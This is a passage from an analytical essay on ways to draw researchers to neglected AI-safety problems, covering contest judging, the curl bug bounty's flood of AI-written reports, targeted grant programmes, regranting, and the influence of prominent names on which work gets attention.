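The judge is equally accurate in both contests. A good entry is eight times as likely to pass as a bad one, so passing multiplies the odds that an entry is good by eight. Those odds rise from 1:4 to 2:1 in the small contest, but only from 1:24 to 1:3 in the large one.

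The large contest still yields twice as many good entries. Finding the extra 6.4 takes 360 hours of reading, or about 56 hours each, compared with about six hours per good entry in the small contest. If the judge's time is worth $50 an hour, each extra good entry costs about $2,800 to find. A foundation might be willing to pay that. For someone in Dai's position who reads everything himself, judging the large contest would take ten weeks of full-time work.

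Which contest is better also depends on what the sponsor plans to do with the entries. If good entries vary in quality in the same way in both contests, the best one has a two-in-three chance of being in the large contest. A sponsor who needs a single excellent idea is better off with the large contest, provided someone can pick that idea out of the 51 entries that pass. A sponsor who plans to publish or fund everything that passes is better off with the small one.

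A second reading helps a lot. If another judge with the same accuracy reads those 51 entries, about 10 good ones and 4 bad ones remain. For another 51 hours of work, the large contest then produces more good entries than the small one, and a slightly higher share of the entries that pass are good. But this assumes the judges make different mistakes. If both mistake confident prose for good work, they will pass the same bad entries.

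### Evidence on contest size and outsiders

Economists have generally advised sponsors to limit the number of entrants because, as in the contest model, entrants put in less effort when they have more rivals. In some models, the ideal number is two. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) tested this advice in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, the study mentioned earlier, using data from about 10,000 software competitions run by the company TopCoder. Entrants in its regular contests had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and software scored their answers.

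TopCoder divided the entrants into virtual rooms of up to 20 people, who competed mainly against each other. Some rooms were smaller because the number of entrants was rarely a multiple of 20 and some registrants didn't show up. Since several rooms worked on the same problem, Boudreau and colleagues could compare rooms of different sizes while adjusting for the competitors' skill. They had 9,661 observations covering 645 problems.

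Each additional competitor lowered the average score in a room by about 4.6 points, from a typical average of 283. The best score fell by only 0.9 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The type of problem made a difference:

- On problems that drew on one area of knowledge, each extra competitor lowered the best score by about 5.5 points.
- On problems that combined several areas, each extra competitor raised the best score by about 2.2 points, although the average still fell.

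Boudreau and colleagues explain this by the variety of approaches that extra competitors bring. A neglected theoretical problem looks much more like the second type, which favours open entry.

Korpeoglu (2015) adds a theoretical reason to keep contests open. With more participants, the runner-up is likely to do better, so anyone who wants to win has to work harder. Korpeoglu concludes that open contests are the best choice more often than earlier research had claimed.

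The TopCoder study doesn't settle Dai's worry, though. Almost all the rooms had 15 to 20 competitors, a much smaller difference than 40 versus 400 entries. The competitors also came from TopCoder's higher division, and the study adjusted for skill, so its results apply to extra competitors who are about as able as the others, while Slepnev and Buhl were worried about weaker ones. And since software did the scoring, judging another entry took almost no effort.

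The earlier finding that people from distant fields did better on scientific challenges is more relevant. It comes from Jeppesen and Lakhani's 2010 study of InnoCentive, a website where organisations post research problems for anyone to solve. According to Boudreau and colleagues, a typical challenge there attracts about 250 people. People choose which challenges to attempt, and a chemist who enters a biology challenge has probably noticed something useful, so the finding doesn't show that a random outsider is better than a specialist.

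Successful open contests also tend to have answers that the sponsor can test. In 2000, Goldcorp, a Canadian mining company, offered $500,000 for finding gold in a disappointing mine. More than 1,400 people took part, and they identified 44 productive new targets. Goldcorp could check the suggestions by drilling, whereas the sponsor of a philosophy prize has no comparable test and has to judge the essays by reading them.

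### Machine-written entries

All this evidence dates from when a plausible entry took real effort to produce. Language models have since removed much of that effort. A person whose time is worth $50 an hour and who spends an eight-hour day on an entry needs an 8% chance of winning $5,000 to break even. If an AI agent can produce the entry in an hour, at the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid for one, the chance needed falls to 0.08%.

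The best-documented flood of machine-written entries comes from software security. Curl is a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its bug bounty, which began in April 2019, paid people who reported security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project, wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that it had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws before he closed it at the end of January 2026.

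| Period | Reward | Reports | Confirmed as security flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | yes | about 6 a month | 15% |
| 2025 | yes | more than double the earlier rate | below 5% |
| Spring 2026 | no | about double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

In July 2025, Stenberg wrote that each report took three or four people 30 minutes to three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. If 15% of reports are real, the team spends 10 to 80 hours per real flaw, and if 5% are real, it spends 30 to 240 hours. These figures are probably too high for the worst reports, which the team can dismiss in minutes. Stenberg had noticed in 2024 that long, well-written bad reports take the most time, because someone has to work out what is wrong with them. Language models are very good at writing such reports, one of which included a detailed record of a crash in a function that did not exist.

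Mild deterrents didn't work. According to LWN, Stenberg first required people to declare whether they had used AI, and they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming had some effect, but not enough.

So Stenberg removed the money, and at first the number of reports fell sharply. He writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that from March they returned in greater numbers than ever. Almost all involved AI, but most were now good, and the share that identified confirmed flaws was back to its old level.

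Ending the reward may have helped drive away the people who were only after money, but AI tools were also improving quickly, and curl changed its reporting system twice in the same period. Other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had seen no similar flood in 2025, so money can't be the whole explanation. On the other hand, Google was still paying for reports about its open-source software when it stopped accepting most of them in October 2026. ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026) quotes Google as saying that the "vast majority" of the automated submissions were invalid. The contrast with curl fits the idea that rewards attract junk, although the two programmes differ in many other ways.

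Better reports did not reduce curl's workload. Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* (2026) that the project received about ten reports a day for several days in late October 2026. In his slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he notes that higher-quality reports take longer to assess, and that many describe a real bug but wrongly call it a security flaw. Several people also run the same tools and report the same thing. Stenberg argued in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the project can't ignore these reports because that would leave its users vulnerable.

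A sponsor of research on a neglected problem may face a similar problem. Many entries could be competent, slightly repetitive and not very important, which makes them slower to reject than nonsense. The 2024 competition on wisdom and philosophy had little obvious trouble with machine-written essays, but models have improved a lot since then. Such entries are also harder to judge than bug reports. Stenberg's team can run the code to see whether it crashes, but a judge may read a bad philosophical argument carefully several times without finding the flaw.

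### Ways to sort entries

Organisers can reduce the work by filtering entries before reading them in full. This table continues the invented example of 400 entries, 16 of them good. In the second row, a judge spends ten minutes on a summary of each entry and passes 70% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. In the third, a language model passes 90% of the good entries and half of the bad ones. The original judge then reads the remaining entries in full.

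| Method | Good entries kept | Bad entries kept | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reading only | 12.8 | 38.4 | 400 |
| Summaries first | 9.0 | 7.7 | 155 |
| Language model first | 11.5 | 19.2 | 206 |

**Short first-stage entries.** Asking for summaries saves the most time here but loses almost four of the good entries that a full reading would find. The loss is likely to be worse for illegible problems, because unfamiliar ideas need more explanation. Language models can also write summaries easily, so a length limit works best when organisers also require something checkable. IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?* quotes Google's April 2026 request for concise reports that contain only a way to reproduce the problem and the material needed to check it. Daniel Andrew of the security company Intruder said that this might exclude some kinds of flaw, but typically the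 less important ones. A philosophy prize has no exact equivalent. Its organisers could ask for one specific case that the entrant's view handles better than rival views, but this would exclude work that mainly raises a new question.

A published list of known failures, like the one in the ELK contest, lets entrants reject their own bad ideas. This moves work from the judge to the entrant, but it catches only failures that someone has already thought of. An AI agent can also revise an entry until it avoids every listed failure but still contains nothing new. Curl automates this kind of screening by requiring proposed code changes to pass about 200 checks before a person reviews them. Stenberg considered this enough in January 2026, but by October he was complaining about long machine-written explanations from people who may not have understood their own changes.

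**Limits on entries per person.** In response, Stenberg allowed each contributor only two open proposals at a time, whether or not they used AI. A prize can easily adopt such a limit, and most honest entrants would lose little. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) shows why one is needed. It describes a single email from Anthropic's automated scanner that listed 45 supposed security flaws, although curl had signed up for that service. People can get around any limit by using several names, so organisers may also need to verify identities or require accounts of a certain age, which makes entering harder for newcomers.

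**Deposits.** A sponsor could charge a $20 deposit and return it to everyone whose entry passes. With the judge in the example, someone who submits a bad entry would lose $18 on average, and someone who submits a good one would lose $4. That would discourage people who send in machine-written text for a tiny chance of winning. But the judge wrongly rejects a fifth of the good entries, and capable newcomers who doubt their own work may not want to risk the money. Stenberg decided against an entry fee for curl because international payments and refunds create work and a fee would keep out some people with real findings. He also thought charging would seem hostile in a project that tries to be open.

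Inviting entrants almost eliminates bad entries, and it can work well when the sponsor knows who is good. In a field of eight people, though, the sponsor could simply offer them grants instead. Invitations also exclude outsiders like those who did well on InnoCentive. In 1418, Florence held an open contest to design its cathedral dome, received more than a dozen proposals and chose one by Filippo Brunelleschi, a goldsmith and clockmaker. A committee that invited only builders would have missed him. However, the organisers had few enough proposals that they could deliberate for more than a year.

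When the AI Alignment Prize closed, one reader suggested accepting nominations so that authors would not have to submit their own work. A nominator has usually read the piece and risks some reputation by recommending rubbish. However, authors whom nobody reads will not be nominated, and they are the people organisers most need to find when a problem is neglected. Nominations also favour finished work, so they suit recognition awards better than prizes meant to start new research. Allowing self-nominations as well would let unread authors enter, but organisers would again have much of the reading to do.

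**AI-assisted first reading.** In the example, a language model halves the reading and loses only about one good entry. A real model might do worse, since it may favour the fluent style that other models produce. It might also reject entries because they are unusual, which would defeat the purpose of inviting outsiders. A safer use is to have the model group near-duplicates and set the reading order. The judge can then read a random sample of the entries ranked last. If that group has 200 entries and a sample of 40 contains two good ones, the whole group probably contains about ten, and the judge should read the rest.

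**Public assessment.** Since 26 October 2026, curl has handled all but the most serious vulnerability reports in public, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that over 90% of reports in recent years could quickly be judged to be below high severity, so only a few need to stay private. A prize could publish its entries and invite comments before the judges read them. This would end anonymous judging and might favour authors with many friends. It would also need people who care about the subject, and a neglected problem may not have them yet.

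## Grants that name the topics a funder wants studied

To attract work on a neglected problem, a funder can publish a request for proposals, a public call for grant applications on topics it names. Applicants submit plans instead of finished work, so those who are rejected lose only the days they spent on a proposal, while a losing prize entrant may have spent weeks or months on research.

### From a list of topics to published work

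The funder first has to choose the topics. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, chooses them when it issues targeted calls for grant applications. NIH staff told the economist Kyle Myers, for his paper *The Elasticity of Science*, that they design these calls to cover areas where the agency has no active grants. Thomas Insel, as director of NIH's mental health institute, said one purpose was to open up "relatively neglected" fields. Members of Congress also request research on particular subjects. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, for example, Congress asked for work on the virus, and NIH included a Zika vaccine in a broader call for countermeasures against many pathogens.

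If a funder lists a neglected topic such as metaphilosophy in the same call as interpretability and evaluations, most of the money will probably go to the latter two, which have many capable applicants. A separate budget for the neglected topic prevents this. NIH, for example, sets money aside for its targeted calls. The funder must then be willing to leave some of the money unspent if few good applications arrive.

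The wording also affects who applies. Some readers of Dai's post accepted his questions but disliked the word "metaphilosophy", so a funder might reach more of them by listing the questions than by relying on the word. But a very detailed description commits everyone to the funder's view of the problem, which is risky when nobody understands the problem well.

Researchers who see the call can ignore it, change their plans, or describe their existing plans in the funder's vocabulary. This last option is the most serious weakness of this kind of funding. It takes a few new sentences, far less work than the months needed to learn a new subject. For example, someone who studies how image classifiers fail on unusual pictures can truthfully say the work bears on whether AI systems will misunderstand human goals. The research may be useful, but if it would have happened anyway, the funder has bought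 very little additional work.

Ordinary reviewing makes this worse because reviewers like proposals with early results and an author who has published on the subject, and a researcher has both for work already under way. NIH's Katz award removes part of this advantage. It is for early-career scientists, requires a change in research direction, and funds projects that have no preliminary data yet.

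Funders without such a rule can read an applicant's last few papers and ask what the applicant will do without the grant. The papers are better evidence than the answer because, as Christiano said about prizes, a sponsor who pays only for work that wouldn't otherwise happen gives people a reason to make their work look that way.

Reviewers then choose among the applications, and they may disagree widely. The University of Wisconsin–Madison describes a simulation in which experienced NIH reviewers scored real proposals, and different reviewers of the same proposal did not agree. NIH had eventually funded all of these proposals, so the reviewers were trying to separate good from very good. They would probably agree more if some of the proposals had been bad. Similarly, the judges of the wisdom and philosophy competition agreed on the best four essays but not on their order.

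Neglected topics also have few qualified reviewers. NIH convenes a separate review group for each targeted call for proposals, partly because risky ones can do badly in its normal process. In a field of eight people, though, anyone qualified to review a proposal probably knows the applicant.

After winning a grant on an obscure topic, a professor may find no postdoctoral researcher with the right background, hire someone from a neighbouring field, and let the project drift towards what that person knows. Funders can miss this drift if they ask for little reporting. OpenAI, for instance, asked the recipients of its 2023 alignment grants only for a brief email every quarter and public results at the end. Light reporting leaves more time for research, but it works best when the funder already trusts the researcher.

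### How hard scientists are to move

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) provides the best measurement of how scientists respond to targeted money. Myers studied which scientists applied to NIH's targeted calls, which typically set aside $2–3 million each for a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children. Of the 20.2 million possible pairings of a scientist with a call, about one in 1,800 resulted in an application.

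Myers measured how close each call was to a scientist's earlier work by comparing the text of the call with the scientist's publications. The similarity of documents a and b is

Sim(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b)

where the sum covers every term j that both documents could contain. The weight w rises with how often a document uses the term, and falls with the square root of how common the term is in the whole literature. Because the formula multiplies two weights, a shared term that is 100 times rarer adds 100 times as much to the score, other things being equal. Two papers that both mention "cells" are therefore barely similar, but two that both mention an unusual virus are very similar.

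He then compared how strongly similarity and money affected the decision to apply. If scientists are as likely to enter a distant call with a lot of money as a close one with less, the difference is the extra money needed to attract them to the more distant topic. Larger sums also attract more rivals, which discourages people from applying. Myers adjusted for this by predicting how many others would enter each call, based on how close it was to their past work.

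A call's closeness to a scientist's work mattered much more than the money it offered. In one version of the analysis, a call one standard deviation closer raised the chance of applying by 17.5 in 10,000, while one standard deviation more money raised it by 4.1 in 10,000. In the other versions that use the same scale and adjust for competition, closeness had roughly three to six times the effect of money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that the effect of being among the closest 1% of scientists was about 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile.

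Available funding would have to be about four times as large to make scientists move one standard deviation further from their past work. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, which puts this at an extra $1 million a year and calls the change "qualitatively small". *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019), an article for a general audience, puts the cost of a 30% change in direction, a common size of change in the data, at about $4 million. That is much more than NIH awards under any of its usual types of grant.

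These changes are small. Suppose a group has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Myers gives three examples of what it might do next, all still within virology: a dengue vaccine trial in the same species, a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, and a new way to track genetic changes in viruses. They represent a typical next project and projects one standard deviation either side of it.

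Some of these switching costs are for laboratory equipment, a single piece of which often costs more than $100,000. Specialised training also makes it harder to find and judge ideas in another field, and scientists have preferences about their work and care what their colleagues think. Myers cites research finding that after a leading scientist dies unexpectedly, people from neighbouring fields move in, possibly because fewer gatekeepers keep them out. Some of the barrier is therefore social, and a larger grant may do little about it.

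The dollar figures probably don't apply to a philosophical problem. The money in Myers's study had to pay for the research as well as persuade scientists to do it, and a philosopher who takes up a new question needs no laboratory. The scientists were also responding to money they might not win, so a guaranteed offer could persuade them for less. And the estimates describe scientists in general, while someone trying to double a field of eight people needs only the eight who are easiest to persuade. This helps explain why EA Crux Project estimates that one career change into AI safety costs only $5,000 to $40,000, since people in a training programme have usually decided that they want to switch.

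The finding about closeness seems more likely to carry over. It suggests that a funder should first look for people whose work already borders on the neglected problem. The funder can find them with an ordinary literature search and write to them personally. In the data Myers used to study winners, a targeted competition drew an average of 25 applications, compared with 367 for an open one. A funder with a narrow topic may be able to name most of the likely applicants before publishing anything.

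### What happens after the money runs out

Myers also tested whether winning a targeted grant changed what people studied. NIH's institutes have different budgets, so a proposal of a given quality might win in one year or institute and lose in another. He compared researchers whose proposals were of similar quality and found that those who won published more, and that their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Citing the working version of the study, ACSH, an American organisation that writes about science and health, puts the increase in publications at 16–24%.

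This is good evidence that applicants did more than rename their existing work, because their later papers changed as well as their proposals. The measure can't rule out renaming entirely, since researchers can also add the right terms to a paper without changing its content. Myers found that the distance applicants moved from their past work did not match, one for one, the distance the call seemed to require. That could mean applicants moved only part of the way toward what the funder wanted, or just that a call and a proposal are different kinds of text.

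The changes faded after four to five years, and many winners went back to their earlier interests. A single round of grants may therefore produce some papers on a neglected problem but no one who keeps working on it. A funder with $100,000 might do better to spend $25,000 a year for four years than to spend it all in one, if $25,000 a year is enough to keep a person involved part-time.

The evidence on the quality of the research is mixed. ACSH quotes the working version as concluding that targeted calls "create more not better science". According to the more favourable abstract of the published version, the extra cost may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue these grants. Both can be true if targeted calls attract prolific scientists without making individual papers better.

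Myers was surprised that research agencies almost never pay for the switch to a new topic itself. In 2019, he knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratory. The Katz award comes close, but it pays for a research project. An AI safety funder could instead pay a researcher from another field to spend three months reading and attending workshops, without writing anything. Some of these people would decide against the topic, and both sides would learn this before committing to a research project.

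### The Future of Life Institute and the Alignment Project

The first large grant programme in AI safety began in January 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, announced that most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics. In March, Tegmark (2015) reported in *AI grant results* that about 300 applicants had requested about $100 million, and called the response "overwhelming" given the short notice and unusual topic.

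Reviewers invited roughly the best quarter of applicants to submit full proposals. Open Philanthropy then added $1,186,000 to the first round, for which the Future of Life Institute had planned about $6 million. According to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, 37 teams received about $7 million. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) reports that the grants ran for three years and that the largest was about $1.5 million. One project aimed to have AI systems learn human preferences by observing people, and another aimed to build a system that could explain its decisions.

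The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, launched a programme of the same type, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with over £15 million. By the time it announced the first awards in 2026, new partners had brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The table compares the two programmes, using figures from AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* for the Alignment Project.

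| | Future of Life Institute, 2015 | Alignment Project, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Money | about $7 million awarded | £27 million available, including for later rounds |
| First applications | about 300 | over 800 |
| Full proposals invited | about 75 | 101 |
| Awards | 37 | 60 |
| Share of first applications funded | 12% | at most 7.5% |
| Share of full proposals funded | about half | 59% |

Both programmes used short first applications, which saves a lot of work. Suppose a short application takes five hours and a full proposal takes 40 (these numbers are invented). The Alignment Project's 800 applicants would then have spent about 8,000 hours across both stages, compared with 32,000 if they had all written full proposals. Rejecting most applicants early also lets a funder give more help to the rest. AISI, for example, worked with shortlisted applicants on their plans and budgets before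 the final review.

The number of applicants suggests that money can attract people to alignment, but it doesn't show that all 800 groups wanted to change research direction. One grant that AISI describes went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for work on its own design for a safe AI system. The grant helps existing alignment research continue and may let LawZero do more of it.

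Another project, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, will apply mechanism design and information design to the control of AI systems. These fields study how rules and information shape people's behaviour. The physicist Eva Silverstein and her colleague Surya Ganguli will study an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) that Silverstein had already helped develop. The new work is testing it at a larger scale and finding out whether more predictable training makes models easier to steer.

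The last two projects seem close to the approach Myers's results would support, because the researchers keep their methods and change the question. An economist who works on information design already knows the hard part and needs to learn only enough about AI to apply it. A sceptic could still call the projects existing work under a new name, and the funder can check for this by looking at the new question. If Silverstein's group published only on how fast its optimiser trains models, AISI would have paid for ordinary machine learning research. If the group published a result on steering, even a negative one, AISI would have paid for something the group might never have looked for otherwise.

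This approach suits problems that another field can restate in its own terms. It would be harder to use for metaphilosophy, because people disagree about what would count as a solution. A funder could still ask specialists in logic or the psychology of reasoning to study particular parts.

### Other large funders

In December 2023, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, offered $10 million through the *Superalignment Fast Grants*. Academic laboratories, non-profits and individual researchers could receive between $100,000 and $2 million each. Graduate students could receive $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline. The simple application and quick decision made applying less work, which matters most to newcomers who doubt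 that they will win.

OpenAI's topics included interpretability and ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. These were already priorities for its own Superalignment team, so the programme mainly brought more people to them. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* reports that OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, about five months after announcing the grants. Researchers who change topics for a funder risk its priorities changing before they have a reputation in the new field. Longer grants and multiple funders reduce this risk.

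Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, published a larger call for proposals in February 2025. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months on technical safety research, and listed 21 research areas. Applicants began with an expression of interest of at most 300 words. Most areas involved experiments on current models, such as finding ways to make them misbehave or looking for evidence of deception inside them. The list also included conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and unconventional approaches to alignment, so theorists could apply, but the call did not guarantee theory any particular share of the money.

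Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic organisation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, gave about $10 million to more than two dozen projects on the science of AI safety in early 2025. It also supports the Alignment Project and paid for the SafeBench prizes. The AI companies have a joint programme too, the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes projects chosen from over 100 proposals. Many are about cybersecurity or dangerous capabilities, but one, at the University of Toronto, studies how sanctions might regulate groups of AI agents. That project belongs to multi-agent alignment, a field in which McAleese counted only 11 people working.

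The same few donors appear repeatedly in these programmes. Open Philanthropy contributed in 2015 and ran its own call ten years later, Schmidt's money supported three of the efforts, and OpenAI gave its own grants before joining the Alignment Project. There are therefore fewer independent opinions about what matters than there are places for a researcher to apply. If these donors all overlook a problem, adding another programme won't necessarily help it. This is a reason for someone like Dai to spend his own money, even though his budget would be tiny compared with theirs.

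### A call on digital minds

In 2025, Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, organised a call with other funders for work on a much smaller topic, digital minds. This is the question of whether AI systems could be conscious or have experiences that matter morally. Like metaphilosophy, it is a philosophical subject that few people in AI safety work on, and no experiment can settle it at present.

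Longview offered separate support for research fellowships, career transitions and applied projects. The career transition fellowships come close to what Myers said was missing, since they pay people to move into the field and not only for finished research. Keeping them separate also makes selection fairer, because a neuroscientist who has never written about AI would look weak next to a specialist with a detailed project but could still be the best candidate for a transition.

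The study of digital minds also has large neighbouring fields. Philosophers of mind have argued for decades about whether a computer could be conscious, and scientists study how to recognise consciousness in animals. Many of these researchers could start contributing after a short period of study. But because the fields are so close, a philosopher can also easily add a paragraph about chatbots to an old argument and call it research on digital minds. Reviewers would need to ask what the applicant expects to learn about AI systems that the old argument did not already imply.

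A funder of metaphilosophy could copy this arrangement on a small scale by offering one research fellowship and two or three short periods of paid reading. The hardest part would be finding suitable researchers in neighbouring fields. A philosopher who studies how philosophers should respond to disagreement might be working on questions very close to Dai's without having heard of AI safety.

### Small grants and regranting

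An individual can run a useful grant programme with less than millions of dollars. In 2015, AI Impacts, which later hosted the wisdom and philosophy competition, won one of the Future of Life Institute's smaller grants. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that the group had received $49,310 for a year of work, plus $8,700 from another institute for the months before. The two grants paid for a part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website. OpenAI's $75,000 graduate student stipend is a more recent guide to the cost of a year of full-time work.

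The simplest way to fund research is to choose someone and offer them a grant. If a donor already knows a good researcher who needs three months to finish a project, publishing a call for proposals would only add delay and paperwork. But donors know few people outside their own circles, and some don't trust themselves to judge a stranger's proposal. Two organisations can help.

The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations, and a small committee chooses which applications to fund. Many applicants are individuals who want a few months' salary for research or retraining. Donors get experienced evaluators without hiring any, but they can't choose the topics. Someone who donates to support work on metaphilosophy may find that the committee considers other work more urgent.

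Manifund, a charity with a public funding website, gives selected people, called regrantors, a budget and lets them award grants largely on their own judgement. Researchers can also describe their projects on the website, where anyone can comment or donate. A donor interested in one neglected problem could fund projects on it directly or give money to a regrantor who understands it.

Regranting works well when knowledge about promising people is scattered. A regrantor may have worked with an applicant or read their drafts, and can act on information that a committee would find insufficient. An odd idea needs to convince only one regrantor rather than a majority. The danger is that regrantors will fund their friends, or people who think as they do. Public explanations of grants and rules about conflicts of interest help, but an unknown researcher still has to get a regrantor's attention. The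 donor can reduce these problems by dividing the money among several regrantors from different backgrounds.

A small grant can also serve as a trial. A donor could pay three people $10,000 each for a month or two, then offer the best one another $50,000, for a total of $80,000. The donor makes the larger decision after seeing their work, and the researchers interrupt their other plans only briefly. Choosing among them is also easier than judging an essay contest, because the donor can talk to all three and see how they respond to objections.

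### Who bears the risk

Grants and prizes may cost a funder the same per useful result. Suppose a project takes $20,000 of a researcher's time and has a 25% chance of producing something useful. Grants for four such projects cost $80,000 and produce one useful result on average. A prize would also have to be $80,000, because a researcher with a one-in-four chance of winning needs that much to expect to recover $20,000. More generally, if a project costs C and succeeds with probability q, each method costs C/q per useful result.

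This equality depends on strong assumptions, including that researchers don't mind risk. Most people do mind the risk of losing $20,000 worth of working time, so the prize would have to be larger. A prize would also favour people with savings, a salary that leaves them free time, or an employer who supports the work. A student or a parent with no spare income can take a grant, provided the funder thinks they can do the work.

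Prizes do better than grants when researchers know more about their own ability than the funder does. For example, a funder might be unable to tell a researcher with a 50% chance of success from one with no chance. Funding both for a total of $40,000 would produce half a useful result on average, so each result would cost $80,000. With a $40,000 prize, only the stronger researcher would have a reason to enter, and each result would cost $40,000. This advantage disappears if the weaker researcher is overconfident and the judges can't recognise bad work.

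A prize relies on researchers to judge their own chances of success, but newcomers to a neglected problem often can't judge them well because hardly anyone has worked on it. Grants therefore seem better when a field is just starting. Once several people have worked on the problem for a year or two, they have a clearer idea of their chances, and judges have earlier work to compare entries with, so a prize becomes more practical.

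If the rules allow the judges to withhold the money, a prize that attracts only bad entries may lose its sponsor mostly reading time, whereas a bad grant costs the full sum. But a grant-maker who notices after two months that a project is failing can discuss a change of plan with the researcher, while a prize sponsor finds out only when the entries arrive. Such conversations would be especially useful for someone in Dai's position, who wants colleagues as well as answers.

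## How prominent people draw researchers to a problem

A well-known person can draw researchers to a problem without paying them. Dai considered using his fame from cryptocurrency to draw people to metaphilosophy. How much this would help depends on what is stopping them, since some potential researchers have never heard of metaphilosophy, while others know about it but see no career in it.

### Five ways to help

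| What the prominent person does | What a researcher gains | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches an audience | Learns that the problem exists | Followers, or access to the press |
| Vouches for the topic | A reason to take it seriously before studying it | A reputation for good judgement on similar questions |
| Makes it safe for careers | Less fear of losing a job or promotion | Standing with the people who hire and review |
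| Convenes people | Colleagues | Enough respect that people accept the invitation |
| Supervises or hires | Training and a salary | Expertise, and an institution or money |

Someone famous in one field can easily draw an audience to a problem in another. In 1998, Dai proposed b-money, an early form of electronic money. The paper that introduced Bitcoin cites it, and the founders of Ethereum named the smallest unit of their currency after him. An interview with him about metaphilosophy could reach many programmers and investors who have never read an AI safety forum.

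The other kinds of help need more than fame. People who admire Dai's b-money have some reason to think he is clever, but little reason to trust his choice of philosophical problems. A philosophy department won't hire someone because a cryptocurrency pioneer likes their topic. Leahy warned in the discussion of *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* that such ideas become "utterly alien" to people even slightly outside the communities that already discuss them. When Dai asked whether he had ever seen this backfire, Leahy did not give a real case, but described a deliberately exaggerated scene in which someone explains metaphilosophy to a politician worried about job losses.

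Dai is also known among AI safety researchers for his work on decision theory. This reputation is much more closely related to the problem than his other one, and he has already used it, in a 2023 essay. More than two dozen later posts and comments link to the essay, including a review of current alignment research, though several are his own. Two years later, he still considered the topic neglected. AI safety researchers had already heard about the problem from someone they respected, so more publicity alone seems unlikely to draw many researchers to it.

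Researchers' worries about their careers may be a larger obstacle. Rethink Priorities reports that participation in the Center for AI Safety's early prizes depended heavily on whether the topic belonged to mainstream research. This suggests waiting until a well-cited paper has formally defined a problem before spending a lot of money to promote it. Rethink Priorities also proposed asking respected machine learning researchers to risk some of their reputation to make alignment research legitimate. They could say that the problem deserves serious work without endorsing existing work.

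### Hidden names on internet standards

The effect of a famous name is hard to measure, because famous people may also do better work. The physicist Lord Rayleigh once submitted a paper that was missing his name. The committee rejected it as the work of a crank, then found merits in it after learning that he wrote it.

Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, found a way to repeat this accident on a large scale. They studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, a volunteer organisation that writes technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit a proposal, and the organisation received about 80 new or revised documents a week, averaging 23 pages, so nobody could read them all. An email announced each one with its title, authors and abstract. From 1999, busy clerical staff sometimes replaced authors' names with "et al."

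Simcoe and Waguespack counted an author as high-status if they had ever chaired one of the organisation's working groups, a position similar to editing a journal. Their main sample contains 3,719 proposals that individuals submitted between 2000 and 2003. For 127 of these, the announcement left out a chair's name.

Staff shortened the lists most often just before meetings, when proposals poured in and each one probably got less attention anyway. Simcoe and Waguespack therefore compared the effect of hiding a chair's name with the effect of hiding an ordinary author's. Their simplest model implies these chances of publication:

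| | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal with a chair among its authors | 15.5% | 3.9% |
| Proposal without one | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Advantage of having a chair | 10.0 points | 3.4 points |

Hiding the name removed about two thirds of the advantage. *Status, Quality, and Attention*, published in 2011, puts the share at up to three quarters. The effect is large for such a small change, since anyone who opened the proposal could still see all the authors on the front page.

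A chair's name seems to have helped a proposal by attracting early readers. When the announcement left out the name, people discussed the proposal on fewer mailing lists. Simcoe and Waguespack suggest that early comments help authors improve a proposal and encourage them to continue. In a separate sample of 1,326 proposals from the working groups themselves, which had often requested them, about 47% were published, and leaving out a chair's name made no difference. Someone without a famous name might therefore draw researchers to a problem nearly as well by getting a respected group to request work on it.

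Simcoe and Waguespack also checked whether well-known names misled readers. If readers had held chairs to a lower standard, the chairs' published proposals should have been worse and attracted fewer citations. Other documents from the organisation cited the chairs' proposals more often than other people's, while patents cited both about equally often. The evidence from academic articles was inconclusive. They tentatively conclude that a well-known name was a useful guide to quality.

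This evidence doesn't show that fame carries over from one field to another. The chairs were famous among the engineers who read the emails, for the same kind of work. The effect of hiding a chair's name disappeared when the model also included the number of standards documents the authors had already published. The effect of hiding a publication record remained, so readers may have been responding to that record. Dai's record in metaphilosophy consists of his essays and doesn't include b-money.

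### When a field loses its star

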